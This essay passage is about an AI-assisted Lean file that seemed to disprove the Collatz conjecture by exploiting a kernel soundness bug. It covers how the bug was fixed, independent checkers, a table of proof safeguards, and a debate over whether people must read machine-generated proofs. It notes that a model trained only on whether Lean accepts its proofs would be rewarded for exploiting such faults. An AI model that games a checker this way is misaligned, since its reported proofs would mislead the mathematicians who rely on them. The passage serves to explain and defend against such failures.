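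On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with help from AI, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because of a fault in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions, so a badly formed expression could get through. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because Lean checks that part before it reaches the kernel. The file skipped that check by using a program that generates Lean code to reach the kernel directly. De Moura describes the fault as a mistake in the software, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

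On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", which no sound checker should accept. Every statement follows from "False", so the file was not evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture. The developers produced a fix one hour after he reported the fault. They released the corrected version the same day, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

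A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the file. Nanoda is a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. It checked the part that Lean's own kernel had skipped, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated fault that had already been fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

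Another fault supports Breitner's explanation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that only six days before the Collatz fix, the developers had repaired a different kernel error, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That error was less serious because, unlike the Collatz fault, it did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from someone who may be dishonest. The notes for a later Lean release list further kernel repairs and recommend no single checker as a complete defence, since some of the faults also got past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

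De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different fault in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The checkers also have to be designed independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

Lean is not unusual in having such faults. Responding to the Collatz file in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson wrote that he had no wish to gloat, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. For all he knew, someone would discover a "monstrous" new one the next day. Ten years earlier, Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, quoted him as knowing of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Strictly speaking,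 the Collatz file isn't such a proof, because the conjecture could still be false.

The quick repair is reassuring, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. A disproof of a famous conjecture immediately attracts experts who expect to find something wrong with it. The same fault in the proof of an obscure and plausible lemma might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Such faults could also matter when models are trained with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, a model would receive the same reward for exploiting a fault as for proving the theorem.

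### Safeguards and what each one misses

No single check deals with all of these problems.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the statement and definitions | Vacuous hypotheses, altered definitions, missing claims | Kernel faults, and errors in the paper's proof |
| A program lists the axioms and uses of `sorry` | Steps that someone assumed without proof | Wrong definitions and kernel faults |
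| A second, independent kernel checks the proof | A fault in one kernel | A wrong statement, which both kernels will accept |
| Someone compares the paper with the formal proof | Repaired, replaced or weakened steps | Kernel faults |
| People read the formal proof itself | Strange steps, unexpected definitions, differences from the paper | Subtle faults in a very long proof |

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` quickly lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on at most three standard ones. If the theorem's proof or any result it relies on uses `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`, even when the `sorry` is in a different file and a text search of the main file would miss it. Any other unfamiliar name needs an explanation, because an added axiom can assume the theorem outright. The list would probably not have exposed the fault in the Collatz file, which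 was a skipped check rather than an extra assumption.

Checking that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem takes expertise, and it may take a long time if the statement rests on many new definitions. It is still the check most worth doing, because the proof assistant's kernel can verify thousands of lines of model-written proof but cannot detect that they prove the wrong theorem.

### Whether anyone has to read generated proofs

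In his talk *AI and Isabelle*, Paulson asks what mathematicians should do with the many formal proofs that models now produce. One answer is to treat them like the output of a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. People have run compiled code since the 1950s without reading it.

Paulson rejects the comparison with compilers. A compiler starts from a language with a precise meaning, but mathematical texts contain gaps and errors, so translating them involves choices that somebody ought to inspect. Formal proofs can also be readable, unlike machine instructions. A model might exploit a soundness bug, as the Collatz file did, and mathematicians want more from a proof than "computer says OK". He therefore argues that people must inspect generated proofs and make them readable, and he recommends Isabelle partly because its structured proofs can be legible.

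One argument against reading formally accepted proofs is that a sound kernel checks every inference, whoever wrote it, so an ugly proof supports its theorem as well as an elegant one. A reader who has checked the statement, definitions and axioms learns nothing more about whether the theorem is true by reading the proof steps. People are also worse than a kernel at checking long derivations, and some proofs are too long to read. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's recent formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take more than 450 days.

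This argument is stronger than Paulson's when the goal is to decide whether a theorem is true. The Collatz file shows that its premise can fail, but a second kernel and an up-to-date version of the first are better protection than a human reader. One of Paulson's examples also supports checking statements first. He used Claude to port the optional stopping theorem, a result about fair games, from Lean to Isabelle. The port was fully automatic and took only hours, but he said he had no idea whether the result was correct. His doubt presumably concerns the statement and the definitions it uses, since the kernel would have checked the inferences, and he could resolve it without reading the whole proof.

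Paulson's case is much stronger when the aim is to learn from a proof or to confirm that a paper's argument works. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but learned little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Whoever rewrites it will have to choose between the paper's argument, which Lean has not fully checked, and the argument in the Lean code, which nobody has yet written up for human readers.
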